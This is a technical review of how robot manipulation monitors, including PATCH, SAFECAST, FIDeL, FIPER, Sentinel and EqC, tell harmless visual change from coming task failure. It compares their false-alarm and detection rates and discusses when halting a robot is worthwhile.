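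If a halt takes half a minute of an operator's time and a failure takes one minute to tidy up, as it might for a robot that drops plastic cups into a bin, halting saves time on average only when the chance of failure is above 50%. In the worked example, 44% of flagged runs fail with the weaker policy and 9% with the more robust one, so the robot should carry on in both cases.

Suppose a robot carries a pan of hot oil, and we value the damage from a spill at 1,000 minutes. A halt is then worthwhile if the probability of failure is above 0.05%, so halting is easily justified even if 91% of halts are needless. But unflagged runs fail far more often than 0.05% of the time too, so someone should supervise every run, whether or not the scene looks new.

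A novelty alarm therefore changes the decision only if the break-even point lies between the failure rates of unflagged and flagged runs. With the weaker policy, those rates are 8% and 44%, so the alarm is useful for a wide range of tasks. With the sturdier policy, they are about 5% and 9%. For a plate-stacking robot that loses five minutes to each breakage, the break-even point is 10%, so halting at a flag is worthwhile only with the weaker policy.

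The rule favours halting too much if help often fails. If a halt prevents only a share $e$ of the damage, the condition becomes $p\,e\,D > c$. Needless halts can lead operators to ignore alarms, which lowers $e$, so justified halts prevent less damage. Stopping can also be dangerous, for example if the robot is holding the pan over a flame.

Conformal calibration doesn't account for the consequences of halts and requests for help. An engineer who allows alarms in 5% of successful runs under familiar conditions gets the same threshold whether the robot is carrying cups or hot oil.

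## Can a detector learn to ignore harmless visual change?

A detector can learn to ignore harmless visual change to some extent. On a real robot, a monitor called PATCH raised an alarm in 4% of test clips with irrelevant clutter, compared with 78% for a plain novelty detector. In simulation, adding runs with distractors and reworded instructions to a failure detector's data roughly halved its false alarms. Engineers can also ask a vision-language model (VLM), a network that answers written questions about images, whether an anomaly matters, but the evidence that this works is weaker. Any of these methods can also suppress a needed alarm.

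### Scoring objects instead of the whole image

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RC-NF*, score only where the handled objects are, instead of the whole image. For the mug robot, a segmentation network would outline the mug in each video frame, and the monitor would sample points inside the outline. A flow model learns from successful demonstrations where such points usually are. The score is

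$$-\log p(x \mid s, \tau)$$

where $x$ is the set of points over a short time window, $s$ is the robot's state and $\tau$ is the task. If the gripper closes and rises while the mug stays on the bench, the points are in an unlikely place for that robot state, and the score goes up.

The formula doesn't include brightness or colour, so a new lamp can raise the score only by spoiling the outline or changing how the robot moves. A moved camera is still a problem, because the points are image positions and would all shift.

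The benchmark that accompanies RC-NF does not test whether the method ignores harmless change, because lighting and backgrounds do not vary. It covers three kinds of robot fault: the gripper stays open when it should grasp, an object slips, or the robot heads for the wrong compartment. RC-NF detected these faults better than the alternatives, with an average AUROC about 8 points above the best of them.

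Schneider, Welte and Rayyes (2026), in *RAFAIL*, score relationships between pairs of things, such as the gripper and a cup, or the cup and a bowl. Before deployment, a VLM looks at demonstrations, lists the relevant objects and compares how important each pair is at different stages of the task. The policy learns to predict this importance, so the robot doesn't need the VLM while it works. Each pair has its own RND detector, which scores an embedding of the two objects' 3D shapes. The robot raises an alarm if, for any pair $k$,

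$$r_k > 0.5 \quad\text{and}\quad s_k > \theta_k$$

where $r_k$ is the pair's predicted importance, $s_k$ its novelty score and $\theta_k$ its threshold. While the robot is reaching for the cup, for example, the cup's position relative to the bowl may hardly matter, so an odd value there should not stop the robot.

Schneider and colleagues tested RAFAIL on three real tasks: placing an object in a bowl, standing up a fallen cup, and pouring a ball from a cup into a bowl. They moved the objects to new positions and put unrelated things in the background. The policy, trained on 12 demonstrations per task, succeeded in 43 of 178 runs.

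| Version of the detector | Successes with an alarm | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| Whole scene | 23 of 43 (53%) | 55 of 135 (41%) |
| Pairs, ignoring importance | 30 of 43 (70%) | 116 of 135 (86%) |
| Pairs, with the importance rule | 5 of 43 (12%) | 79 of 135 (59%) |

Splitting the scene into pairs did not reduce false alarms by itself. One reason may be that any single pair can stop the robot, so more pairs mean more chances of a false alarm. Adding the importance rule removed 25 false alarms, but it also suppressed the alarms in 37 runs that failed. On the pouring task, it removed no false alarms and missed five more failures.

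Schneider and colleagues did not report the runs with background objects separately from the runs with moved objects, so these results don't show whether background objects stopped having an effect. A stray object could still have one, since the policy predicts importance from the 3D points of the whole scene. With only 43 successes, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 25%.

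### Watching where the arm is about to go

Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *PATCH*, tested irrelevant clutter directly. Their monitor uses the policy's current action chunk to decide which part of the image matters:

1. It computes the path that the gripper will follow and draws it, with a margin, onto the image from an overhead camera. This area is the corridor.
2. A network predicts how each small patch of the image should look, given recent images, the robot's state and its actions.
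3. The monitor scores how unlikely each patch's real appearance is and discounts changes that the robot's own movement explains.
4. It raises an alarm only if unexplained change stays inside the corridor for several frames.

The network starts from the previous image and predicts what will change. A plate that has been on the bench since the start is therefore easy to predict, even if no demonstration included it.

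The test used 400 short clips from real runs of two tasks, folding a towel and placing a cup on a rack. The table gives the share of clips that triggered an alarm. Only a lasting obstruction in the corridor should have triggered one.

| Detector | No change | Clutter outside the corridor | Brief obstruction | Lasting obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA-kmeans | 1% | 78% | 90% | 99% |
| Patch changes, whole image | 9% | 12% | 97% | 98% |
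| Patch changes, corridor only | 5% | 4% | 91% | 97% |
| PATCH | 5% | 4% | 7% | 97% |

This is good evidence that a detector can ignore static clutter. Most of the improvement over PCA-kmeans came from scoring changes in individual patches, which cut the rate from 78% to 12%. Restricting the score to the corridor cut the rate to 4%. The other parts of PATCH mainly helped with brief obstructions.

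Zhou, Qiu and colleagues labelled each clip by the type of event, not by whether the run would have succeeded, so the 4% is not quite a false-alarm rate in the sense used here. Their policies succeeded in over 90% of undisturbed runs, so clutter away from the arm's path probably caused few failures, but they did not measure how many.

Clutter also changes less of the image than a new lamp or tablecloth does. In a separate demonstration, the researchers changed the mat under the task and added clutter. PATCH did not raise an alarm until a piece of foam paper entered the corridor and stayed there. The mat is a useful case because the arm passes over it, so the corridor can't exclude it. But this was an illustration, without a count of runs or alarms.

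They did not report a lighting test. A lamp switched on during a run might be harder for PATCH than one that was on from the start. When a patch looks wrong, PATCH stores the predicted appearance in memory instead of the real one, so that an obstacle doesn't start to look normal after a few frames. The same rule could make the new light look wrong for the rest of the run.

PATCH relies on the exact position of its overhead camera, so if the camera were bumped, the monitor would draw the corridor over the wrong part of the bench.

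### Adding harmless changes to the data

Another approach keeps the whole input but gives the detector examples of harmless change. *SAFECAST* does this for the failure detector from *SAFE*, which learns from labelled outcomes instead of measuring novelty.

*SAFE* trains a small network, called a probe, on a VLA's internal activations just before its final layer. At every time step, the probe estimates the risk that the current run will fail. The alarm threshold at time $t$ is

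$$\delta_t = \mu_t + q_\alpha$$

where $\mu_t$ is the average risk score of successful calibration runs at that time. Conformal calibration sets the margin $q_\alpha$ for a chosen false-alarm rate $\alpha$.

A probe trained on outcomes can learn to ignore a new lamp, but only if the training runs include different lamps. Otherwise, a new lamp could shift the activations in a direction that the probe associates with failure.

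SAFECAST supplements the training data, the calibration data or both with runs that contain harmless changes. In simulation, the changes are distractor objects and reworded instructions. On a real robot, they also include clutter, new background textures, and some new objects and layouts. The researchers run the policy again under each change and record the outcome. A successful run next to a plush toy is evidence that the toy is harmless, while a failed run gives the probe an example of failure with the toy present.

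#### Results on the real robot

The main measure is F1, which combines alarm precision $P$ with the share of failures caught, $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

For π0 on a real arm, the F1 score averaged over nine values of $\alpha$ rose from 0.41 with *SAFE* to 0.54 with SAFECAST. Adding the new runs only to the training data did slightly better, at 0.58. All three scores are below the 0.73 that a detector would get by raising an alarm in every run.

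The constant alarm scores well on F1 because about 58% of the test runs failed. It catches every failure, and about 58% of its alarms are correct. But it would also stop every successful run, so F1 is a poor measure of false alarms when failures are common.

SAFECAST scored lower because it missed many failures. At $\alpha = 0.1$ its F1 was 0.30, which implies that it caught about a fifth of them, assuming its alarms were at least as precise as random ones. SAFE caught about a tenth. On a second policy, π0-FAST, SAFECAST raised average F1 from 0.75 to 0.81, just above the 0.77 that a detector would score by always raising an alarm.

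#### An unusual AUROC

For π0 on the real robot, the AUROC is 0.26 for SAFE and 0.38 for SAFECAST, but the detectors aren't necessarily worse than guessing. An ordinary AUROC covers every threshold, from one that flags nothing to one that flags everything, while the SAFECAST paper measures the area only between the thresholds for $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.9$. If the false-alarm rate goes from 13% to 58% over that range, even a detector that catches every failure scores only 0.45.

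This is what happened with π0 in simulation, where the probes caught essentially every failure at every threshold. The appendix has no table of false-alarm rates, but for this policy they can be worked out. The test had 1,546 successes and 860 failures. With $R = 1$, an F1 of 0.807 means a precision of 67.6%, so the 860 correct alarms came with about 411 false ones, or 27% of successes. The same calculation gives the other rates:

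| Intended false-alarm rate | *SAFE* | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 10% |
| 10% | 27% | 13% |
| 20% | 33% | 20% |

The derived rates also reproduce the published AUROC values. Between $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.9$, the false-alarm rate rises by 0.33 for SAFE and 0.45 for SAFECAST, as reported. SAFECAST's higher AUROC here mostly reflects a lower false-alarm rate at the strictest threshold.

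At the 10% target, the extra runs halved false alarms without increasing missed failures. This is stronger evidence than PATCH's clips in one respect, because the labels come from the outcomes of completed runs. However, failed runs usually last longer, so some correct alarms may have come too late to help.

The test also pooled many kinds of change from LIBERO-Plus, so the improvement may not apply equally to each. Making the added runs more varied did not reliably help. The researchers tried three lighting conditions and three table surfaces (red, blue and marble), but pooling the extra visual and language changes generally gave worse F1 than using only distractors and paraphrases. Every probe received the same number of training updates, so probes with more varied data may have needed longer training.

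To collect this data, someone has to run the robot under each change and label the outcome. For π0 on the real arm, the researchers had 76 runs for training and 72 for calibration, and only 23 of the calibration runs were successes that could be used to set the threshold. Simulation can replace some of this work. A probe trained in simulation and calibrated on real runs reached an average F1 of 0.52, compared with 0.48 for one trained and calibrated only on real runs.

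### Asking a vision-language model

FIDeL, the detector that Rolland and colleagues built, keeps the novelty alarm but asks a VLM to check it. It first divides each demonstration image into patches and stores the average features of each patch, and how much they vary, at every moment of the task. At runtime it uses optimal transport, a way of finding the cheapest overall match between two sets:

$$W_t = \min_{\gamma} \sum_{p,\,p^*} \gamma_{p p^*}\, M_{p p^*}(t)$$

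Here $M_{pp^*}(t)$ measures how different the current patch $p^*$ looks from the stored patch $p$ at moment $t$, and $\gamma_{pp^*}$ is how much of one patch the method assigns to the other. The novelty score is the lowest $W_t$ over all stored moments, so a slow run can still match well.

If the mug is slightly to the left of its usual place, its patches can still closely match the stored mug patches. Matching helps much less with a new lamp, which can change every patch.

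FIDeL also makes a heatmap of the patches that match poorly. If enough of them exceed their thresholds, it sends the heatmap to Qwen 2.5, a VLM with about 7 billion parameters, with the current image, a reference image from the best-matching moment and a description of the task. The VLM then classifies the anomaly as harmless or a failure.

The *BotFails* test set has 144 episodes. Without the VLM, FIDeL's true-negative rate on a soldering task fell by 23 percentage points when harmless anomalies were counted as normal. With the VLM, FIDeL flagged 85.8% of failure frames and left 74.8% of the other frames unflagged.

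Rolland and colleagues don't report how many false alarms the VLM removed or how many failures it wrongly dismissed. They show one soldering episode in which it removed some false alarms but introduced a few missed failures. FIDeL still flagged about a quarter of the frames without a failure, and it would probably interrupt a larger share of runs.

On their project page, Rolland and colleagues report that FIDeL classified about 79% of frames correctly on BotFails and 78% on a soldering task performed by a learned policy. The soldering result is useful because a passer-by might disturb a learned policy, while the human operators in BotFails would carry on.

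### How reliable are these judges?

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested VLMs on 2,197 manipulation attempts from 14 public sources, 12 of them real-world. About three quarters of the failures occurred naturally. Models fine-tuned to detect robot failures did worse than general-purpose VLMs, except for the smallest one. They also did worse than the pretrained models they started from.

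Narrow training data may be part of the reason. Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues argue in *Guardian* that a shortage of varied failure examples severely limits how well such models generalise, and they create more by altering successful runs. For now, the FailBench results favour a capable general model over a specialist one. But those results may not carry over to FIDeL, because FailBench tests whether a model can tell if an attempt succeeded, while FIDeL uses its VLM to judge during the run whether an anomaly matters.

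A VLM's reliability also depends on the type of failure. On RC-NF's benchmark, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 had AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.91 when the gripper failed to close. When the robot moved a book towards the wrong compartment, their AUROCs were 0.49 to 0.53, about the same as guessing. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

A monitor's speed can matter as much as its accuracy. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues compared PATCH with a monitor based on GPT-4o in 20 real-robot trials with obstructions. GPT-4o gave 17 correct signals of an obstruction and PATCH gave 18. But GPT-4o took 2.85 seconds per answer and sometimes replied after the arm had made contact. It also recognised that the obstruction had gone in only 4 trials. The robot finished its task in 3 trials with GPT-4o and 17 with PATCH.

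FIDeL reduces the delay by calling its VLM only after a novelty alarm. But under a new lamp, nearly every frame could raise an alarm and trigger a call. Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that too many false alarms would slow the system down.

### When the ignored change matters

A detector that ignores part of a scene can miss a failure that starts there. Schneider and colleagues warn that RAFAIL may miss failures involving properties of the whole scene or objects that are not on its list. PATCH might not react to a fallen rack until the arm's planned path reaches it.

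Whether an object is harmless can depend on where it is. One of FIDeL's examples of a harmless anomaly is a few loose screws on the work surface during soldering. If one were under the circuit board, it could tilt the board and spoil the joint. The VLM would have to detect a difference of a few centimetres in the screw's position, and a general rule that loose screws are harmless would be wrong when the screw is under the board.

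SAFECAST's simulated training data have a similar gap, because the researchers chose distractors that did not block the robot's normal path. A probe trained on these data may learn that clutter is usually safe without training on any examples where clutter blocks the path.

FIDeL's matching can also miss a misplaced object. It compares how patches look and ignores how far apart they are, so a mug on the wrong shelf may still closely match the stored mug. Rolland and colleagues note that FIDeL can miss small misplacements and steps done in the wrong order, such as button presses.

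A detector that scores only the gripper and the mug can't respond to glare from a new lamp. If the glare makes the robot reach beside the mug, the alarm may come only when the gripper closes on nothing. RAFAIL's alarms did tend to come closer to the moment of failure than those of competing detectors, especially on two of its three tasks.

Researchers can check whether a detector ignores too much by testing it on harmless and harmful versions of the same change. PATCH did this for objects by comparing clutter outside the arm's path with obstructions inside it. An equivalent test for lighting would run the policy under many different lights and report alarm rates separately for successful and unsuccessful runs. SAFECAST comes close because it labels runs by outcome, but its test results combine lighting with every other kind of change.

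## Do a robot's actions tell harmless change from coming failure?

A robot's actions can help distinguish harmless change from coming failure to some extent. A policy that isn't disturbed by a new tablecloth should keep planning much the same motions, so a monitor can score the planned motions instead of the image. In a simulated task with boxes of unfamiliar sizes, one such score raised no alarm in 93% of successful runs, while novelty detectors flagged every successful run. But most tests of these scores changed the objects, not the lighting or background. The largest test that did include visual changes reports only a combined false-alarm rate, with no separate figure for those changes.

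### What a steady plan looks like

Many recent policies are partly random, so the same image can lead to a different action chunk each time. A monitor can sample several chunks and compare them. If the mug robot's policy has little uncertainty about the task, the samples agree on where the gripper should go, and each new plan roughly continues the previous one. A harmless new lamp should not disrupt either pattern. If the lamp's glare hides the mug's handle, the samples may scatter, or successive plans may swing back and forth.

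The robot's motions still seem to help predict failure when the scene looks different. In Zhu and colleagues' altered scenes, simple statistics of the robot's commands predicted failure fairly well.

Disagreement can also be harmless. Suppose half the demonstrations grasp the mug by its handle and half by its rim. Samples split between the two grasps differ widely, but either grasp would work. Lee, Kang and Kuo (2024), in *Diff-DAgger*, show that having several valid actions misleads monitors that compare copies of a policy, such as EnsembleDAgger. In their toy example, a robot can go around a circle clockwise or anticlockwise. Where the paths divide, the copies disagree even though the training data cover that point well.

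Their alternative needs only one policy. A diffusion policy learns by taking a demonstrated chunk, adding random noise and predicting what was added. At runtime, the monitor adds noise to the chunk the policy has just planned and measures how well the network predicts that noise:

$$\mathcal{L}(o,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\,\big\lVert \epsilon - f_\theta(o,\ \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,a + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,\ t)\big\rVert^2$$

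Here $o$ is the observation, $a$ the planned chunk, $\epsilon$ the noise and $f_\theta$ the network's prediction. The step $t$ determines $\alpha_t$, which sets how much of the chunk remains after noise is added. The error should be small for either grasp, because the demonstrations contain both. The robot asks for help if the error stays above a chosen percentile of the training errors for several steps in a row.

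Lee and colleagues tested this on three simulated tasks, with 100 runs of each and policies that succeeded about half the time. The F1 score for predicting failure, averaged over the tasks with camera input, was 42.7% higher than with an ensemble. The runs differed only in their random starting positions, so the test doesn't show how a new lamp would affect the detector's score. That score could rise even if the plan is good, because the network also receives the image and has never predicted noise under that lamp.

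### Alarming only when the scene is new and the plan is uncertain

FIPER, the detector that Römer and colleagues proposed in 2025, combines a novelty score with an indecision score. The novelty score applies random network distillation to the policy's embedding, as described earlier. The indecision score is the entropy of the sampled action chunks.

To compute the entropy, FIPER samples a batch of chunks, between 30 and 256 depending on the task. For each future step, it divides the space around the predicted gripper positions into small cells and counts how many samples fall into each. If $p_c$ is the share in cell $c$, the entropy of that step is

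$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

FIPER then adds up the entropies of all the steps in the chunk. Suppose it samples 32 chunks for the mug robot. If all 32 put the gripper in the same cell at a given step, the entropy of that step is 0 bits. If half put it in one cell at the handle and half in one cell at the rim, the entropy is 1 bit. If every sample lands in a different cell, it is 5 bits. The variance could be largest in the handle-or-rim case, where the policy has two good options.

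FIPER sums each score over a sliding window of recent steps and raises an alarm only if both sums exceed their thresholds at the same time. It should therefore not raise an alarm when the scene is unfamiliar but the robot's plan is decisive, or when the robot hesitates briefly in a familiar scene.

#### Unfamiliar successes against familiar failures

A useful failure detector should give successful runs in unfamiliar situations lower scores than failed runs in familiar ones. Römer and colleagues found that both of FIPER's scores, one for novelty and one for action entropy, did this on average. The gap was larger for the novelty score than for PCA-kmeans or logpZO, and larger for the entropy score than for two other action-based scores.

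The comparison uses only three simulated tasks because the two real tasks had no familiar test runs. Based on the reported success rates, it includes roughly 180 familiar failures and 430 unfamiliar successes. The gap between successes and failures was also generally smaller for the action-based scores than for the novelty scores. This is some evidence against the idea that actions distinguish success from failure better than novelty does, at least when actions are scored one step at a time.

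Averages can also mislead. PCA-kmeans had a clear gap between successful and failed runs but still flagged most of the successes.

#### Both signals or either one

The table shows how the alarms performed across all five tasks. It gives the time of a correct alarm as a fraction of the longest allowed run.

| Alarm rule | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes without an alarm | Time of correct alarm |
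|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores high | Band over the whole run | 72% | 84% | 47% |
| Both scores high | Constant | 59% | 87% | 45% |
| Both scores high | Set separately at each step | 91% | 65% | 30% |
| Either score high | Band over the whole run | 98% | 18% | 8% |
| Either score high | Constant | 93% | 43% | 20% |
| Either score high | Set separately at each step | 100% | 5% | 2% |

Requiring both scores to cross their thresholds before raising an alarm greatly reduces false alarms. With thresholds set separately at each step, 65% of successful runs trigger no alarm, instead of 5%, and the method still catches 91% of failures. Römer and colleagues prefer this setting because it gives the best balance of accuracy and early warning.

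With this threshold, FIPER still interrupts 35% of successful runs. The proof of a bounded false-alarm rate covers only the other two kinds of threshold. With those, FIPER raised alarms in 13% to 16% of successful runs, more than the intended 1% to 10%, because many test runs had unfamiliar objects.

The combination seems better than novelty alone. LogpZO also raised no alarm on 84% of successful runs, but it caught only 55% of failures, compared with 72% for FIPER with a band. Römer and colleagues chose each method's window and threshold type by its results on these same tasks, so all the figures may be somewhat too high.

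#### How much the novelty half adds

Using entropy alone detected 92% of failures and avoided false alarms in 56% of successful runs. Adding the novelty condition raised the share of successful runs without false alarms to 65% without missing more failures. Nearly all of this gain came from the real-robot tests. In the three simulated tasks, the share rose by only one to three percentage points. In the real-robot tests, it rose from 64% to 70% for folding a rope into a pretzel and from 60% to 93% for pushing a chair under a table, but each test had only 20 runs.

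FIPER's tests changed the objects but not the lighting or background, so they don't show how it would respond to a new lamp or tablecloth. If a new lamp kept the novelty score above its threshold for the whole run, that condition for an alarm would always be met, and entropy alone would decide whether to stop the robot. In FIPER's tests, entropy alone raised an alarm in 44% of successful runs.

The rate could be lower under a new lamp, because a lamp leaves the correct motion unchanged, while a differently sized block can call for a different grasp and so make the policy hesitate. Testing this would require running FIPER with the lamp as the only change.

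### Comparing each plan with the last one

Sentinel, the monitor introduced in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, checks whether the plan changes abruptly. In the box-closing task, the policy plans 16 actions, carries out the first four and then makes a new 16-action plan. The last 12 actions of the old plan therefore cover the same moments as the first 12 of the new one.

Sentinel samples many chunks at both times and measures the distance $D$ between the two sets of overlapping actions. Comparing sets rather than single plans prevents an alarm merely because the policy happened to sample the handle once and the rim the next time. The score, called STAC, adds up these distances over the run:

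$$\eta_t = \sum_{i} D(\text{old plan}_i,\ \text{new plan}_i)$$

The reasoning is that a policy's plan contains an implicit prediction of what will happen next. The new plan should therefore resemble the old one when events go as expected, but the two may diverge if the gripper misses the lid.

A policy can also make the same mistake consistently, so Sentinel adds a second monitor. Twice per run, a VLM receives the images so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. It writes and answers its own questions about the robot's movements, then labels the run as acceptable or failing. Sentinel raises an alarm if either monitor does, whereas FIPER requires both of its signals to indicate failure.

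#### Boxes of unfamiliar sizes

The box-closing test described earlier is the clearest example of novelty detectors flagging runs that action scores do not flag. The table compares the detectors on the unfamiliar boxes.

| Detector | Failures caught | Successes without an alarm | Average time of correct alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty in the policy's embedding | 100% | 0% | 1.6 s |
| Variance of planned actions | 28% | 100% | 17.3 s |
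| Diffusion loss, similar to Diff-DAgger's | 100% | 94% | 14.5 s |
| STAC | 99% | 93% | 14.7 s |
| Video check with GPT-4o | 69% | 95% | 21.0 s |
| STAC and video check | 100% | 90% | 14.3 s |

The novelty alarm came after 1.6 seconds, presumably because the box looked unfamiliar from the start. STAC and the diffusion loss raised alarms much later but distinguished most successes from failures. Variance missed most failures, perhaps because some failing policies repeated nearly the same wrong motion.

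The diffusion loss did as well as STAC here. But only STAC had a balanced accuracy above 90% on Push-T, the block-pushing task, where the robot can approach the block from several directions.

#### Does the score mostly measure time?

Römer and colleagues obtained a much weaker result for STAC on the same Push-T runs. It raised no alarm in 93% of successful runs but caught only 49% of failures, for a balanced accuracy of 71%. They summed the score over a 15-step window instead of the whole run and averaged the results over several threshold settings. They argue that a running total detects many failures simply because failed runs last longer.

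That may explain part of STAC's high detection rate. It is a poor explanation for the successes that STAC did not flag in the box-closing test, because the novelty scores there were also running totals and still flagged every success.

FIPER has the same problem to some degree. Its preferred windows are 25 and 50 steps, but Push-T runs last at most 38 steps and chair runs at most 22, so both sums cover the whole run on the chair task, and the 50-step sum does on Push-T. Comparing each step with the same step in past successful runs should limit the effect.

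### Following how an action takes shape

EqC (Zhang et al., 2026) combines a policy with a monitor that examines how the policy arrives at a plan. The policy starts with a random action chunk and improves it in ten small steps. A network assigns every chunk a number called its energy (here, higher is better), and each step moves the chunk in the direction that raises its energy fastest.

Training uses straight lines from random chunks to demonstrated ones and fixes how steeply the energy should rise along each line. If $x_t$ is the point a fraction $t$ of the way from a random chunk $\epsilon$ to a demonstrated chunk $a$, the remaining rise should be

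$$E(a,z) - E(x_t,z) = \lVert a-\epsilon \rVert^2\, C(t)$$

where $z$ is the observation and instruction, and $C(t)$ is a known curve. With the researchers' settings, $C$ is 3.6 at the start, 1.6 halfway and 0 at the end.

At runtime, the monitor has no demonstration to compare with, so it uses the policy's final chunk as the line's endpoint. It estimates each intermediate chunk's position along the line and compares the remaining rise in energy with the curve's value at that position. If the remaining rise at the halfway point is 1.0 per unit of squared distance and the curve's value is 1.6, the discrepancy is 0.6. The monitor averages the sizes of these discrepancies to get a score, and raises an alarm only after several high scores in a row.

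The shape of the path matters more than the energy. A monitor that used only the final energy had an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.92 for the full score on the same runs. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower result to the energy varying from scene to scene.

#### Results on LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus

The main test pooled runs from LIBERO with runs under all seven types of change in LIBERO-Plus, so it included new lighting and backgrounds, unlike the FIPER and Sentinel tests.

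| Policy and score | AUROC | Failures caught | Successes with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 with Diff-DAgger's loss | 0.84 | 61.3% | 10.2% |
| EqC policy with a Diff-DAgger-style loss | 0.89 | 72.8% | 8.8% |
| EqC policy with EqC's score | 0.92 | 77.9% | 8.5% |

The middle row helps separate the monitor's effect from the policy's. AUROC rose from 0.84 to 0.89 with the change of policy, which is over half of the total improvement. EqC's score then added 0.04.

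Zhang and colleagues set the threshold behind the 8.5% rate on 1,203 runs, a tenth of the total. Those runs included labelled failures and every type of change in the test, so an engineer who calibrates only on familiar successes should not expect the same rate. The false-alarm rates of over 60% reported earlier for novelty detectors came from thresholds set without any such examples, so they can't be compared directly with the 8.5%.

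Run length may have helped here too. An alarm in this test required 11 high scores in a row, so a run with fewer than 11 rounds of planning couldn't trigger one. For all three combinations, AUROC was higher when the rule required 13 high scores than when it required three.

#### Visual changes alone

The pooled false-alarm rate of 8.5% is consistent with any rate from zero to 39% under new lighting or backgrounds. Runs with those two types of change made up 18% of the calibration runs and, judging by the policy's success rates, about 22% of the successes. The rate among those successes would be 39% if every false alarm had occurred there, and zero if none had.

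Appendix B of the EqC paper breaks the results down by type of change for only one measure, the time saved by stopping failed runs early. The table gives this saving as a percentage of the time limit, using thresholds chosen with hindsight.

| Score | Lighting | Background | Image noise | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diff-DAgger | 32.5% | 32.3% | 37.3% | 44.2% |
| EqC | 39.7% | 30.2% | 41.5% | 53.4% |

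EqC saved more time than Diff-DAgger under new lighting but slightly less with new backgrounds. It also saved less time with new backgrounds when the alarm required 4 or 13 high scores in a row. These figures cover only failed runs, so they don't show whether either monitor raised false alarms during successful ones.

#### Asking for help and learning from it

Energy-Gated DAgger uses EqC's alarm to request a demonstration. When the score stays high, an expert takes over and completes the task. The developers then retrain the policy on the recording.

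On a real two-armed robot, 30 recoveries raised success at block stacking from 0% to an average of 96.7%. With the same amount of data, success reached 80.0% with a different policy when a Diff-DAgger alarm triggered help, and 58.3% with the EqC policy when a skilled person decided when to step in. On garment folding, 12 recoveries raised success from 30.0% to 98.3%.

This suggests that the alarms came at useful moments, since the person watching used the same controller and starting policy. It doesn't show how many alarms were needless, because the comparison fixed the amount of recovery data and even a needless alarm adds a demonstration.

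Zhang and colleagues also replaced the human expert with an agent based on GPT-6 Astra, after it had practised folding and taking over on the robot. Six of the agent's recoveries raised the success rate for garment folding from 30% to 100% in 20 trials. If agents can answer such requests more widely, a false alarm will use robot time and computing but may not interrupt a person.

### Judging a new scene by its results

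Actions are still indirect evidence about success. The method of Farid and colleagues, introduced earlier, uses outcomes instead and reacts only when the robot performs worse than a guaranteed bound. It first trains a policy in $m$ environments and computes a limit on its expected cost, such as its rate of failed grasps:

$$\overline{C} = C_S + \sqrt{\frac{D_2 + \ln\!\big(2\sqrt{m}/(\delta/2)^3\big)}{2m}}$$

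$C_S$ is the average cost in training, and $D_2$ measures how far training moved the distribution of possible policies from its starting point. The limit holds with probability $1-\delta$.

The robot then makes several attempts in the new setting. Suppose its failure rate must not exceed 10%. If the true rate were 10%, the chance of four or more failures in five attempts would be less than 1 in 2,000, so if the robot fails four of five attempts under a new lamp, the lamp is almost certainly a problem. One failure in five is unremarkable, since at least one would occur 41% of the time at that rate. The calculation does not depend on how unfamiliar the lamp looks.

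The method can also indicate that performance is within the expected range, or that there is too little evidence to tell. That could be useful after a robot moves to a new bench. If several trial runs go well, an engineer has a reason to add the new lighting to a novelty detector's reference data.

However, the guarantee needs many training environments to be useful. With 1,000 of them and $\delta = 0.01$, the limit is at least 10 percentage points above the failure rate in training. With 50, the margin is at least 43 points, even if $D_2$ is zero, so comparing failures against the limit would reveal only severe problems.

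Someone also has to accept any failures in the trial runs, and the method still can't decide whether to stop the current run.

### Where action scores go wrong

A policy can plan the wrong motion confidently and consistently. After the camera move described earlier, for example, the mug robot's samples may all target the same spot beside the mug, and each plan may continue the last one. In Sentinel's tests on such consistent failures, STAC detected only 44%. Adding the video check raised this to 93% but also increased the false-alarm rate by 7%.

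The video check also has limits. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to reply. When given a single image instead of a video, it labelled every box-closing run a failure. Newer models may be faster and more accurate. On a real chair-pushing task, the two monitors together caught all 10 failures and raised one false alarm in 10 successful runs.

EqC could also miss confident mistakes. Its score uses the policy's own final chunk as the line's endpoint, so it measures whether the refinement was orderly, not whether the chunk leads to the right place. It might not raise an alarm if a policy smoothly refines a plan to grasp the wrong can.

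**Late alarms.** An action score can rise only after the problem has affected the plan. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* states that its monitor detects failures as they occur and does not aim to predict them. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), a dissertation that includes Sentinel, describes the same approach as detecting impending failures. The box-closing results fit the first description better, because correct STAC alarms came after nearly 15 seconds on average. Diff-DAgger and EqC wait for several high scores in a row, which delays an alarm further.

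Even when it required both conditions for an alarm, FIPER raised alarms in 43% of successful sorting runs and 56% of successful Push-T runs. Inconsistent demonstrations can make a policy's sampled actions vary widely even when it is doing well. Setting a separate threshold for each step can also cause false alarms when a robot grasps an object on its second try, because its scores no longer line up with those of past successes.

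A new lamp could cause the same kind of hesitation without causing a failure. If the mug robot samples several slightly different grasps under the lamp, the entropy rises even if all of them work. The alarm is then false, although the lamp has disturbed the policy.

A longer window can suppress such alarms, but it delays warnings. Römer and colleagues suggest choosing the window length to suit the job. In a warehouse, a misplaced item is rarely dangerous and a person has to check every alarm, so a longer window makes sense. In robot-assisted surgery, an early warning may be worth more false alarms.

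## Do visually robust policies make novelty alarms obsolete?

When a policy is visually robust, novelty alone is a poor reason to halt the robot. If failures are rare, most alarms set off by a new lamp or tablecloth are false, and for a large pretrained policy it isn't clear which data should define a familiar scene. Novelty measures can still improve an alarm based on the robot's actions, though they help less as the policy gets better. They have also predicted fairly well which conditions will make a policy perform worse.

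### Why better policies make the alarms worse

The basic objection, which Römer and colleagues state in their paper on FIPER, is that a pure novelty detector goes off in any new situation, including those the policy can handle. As policies improve, they can handle more new situations.

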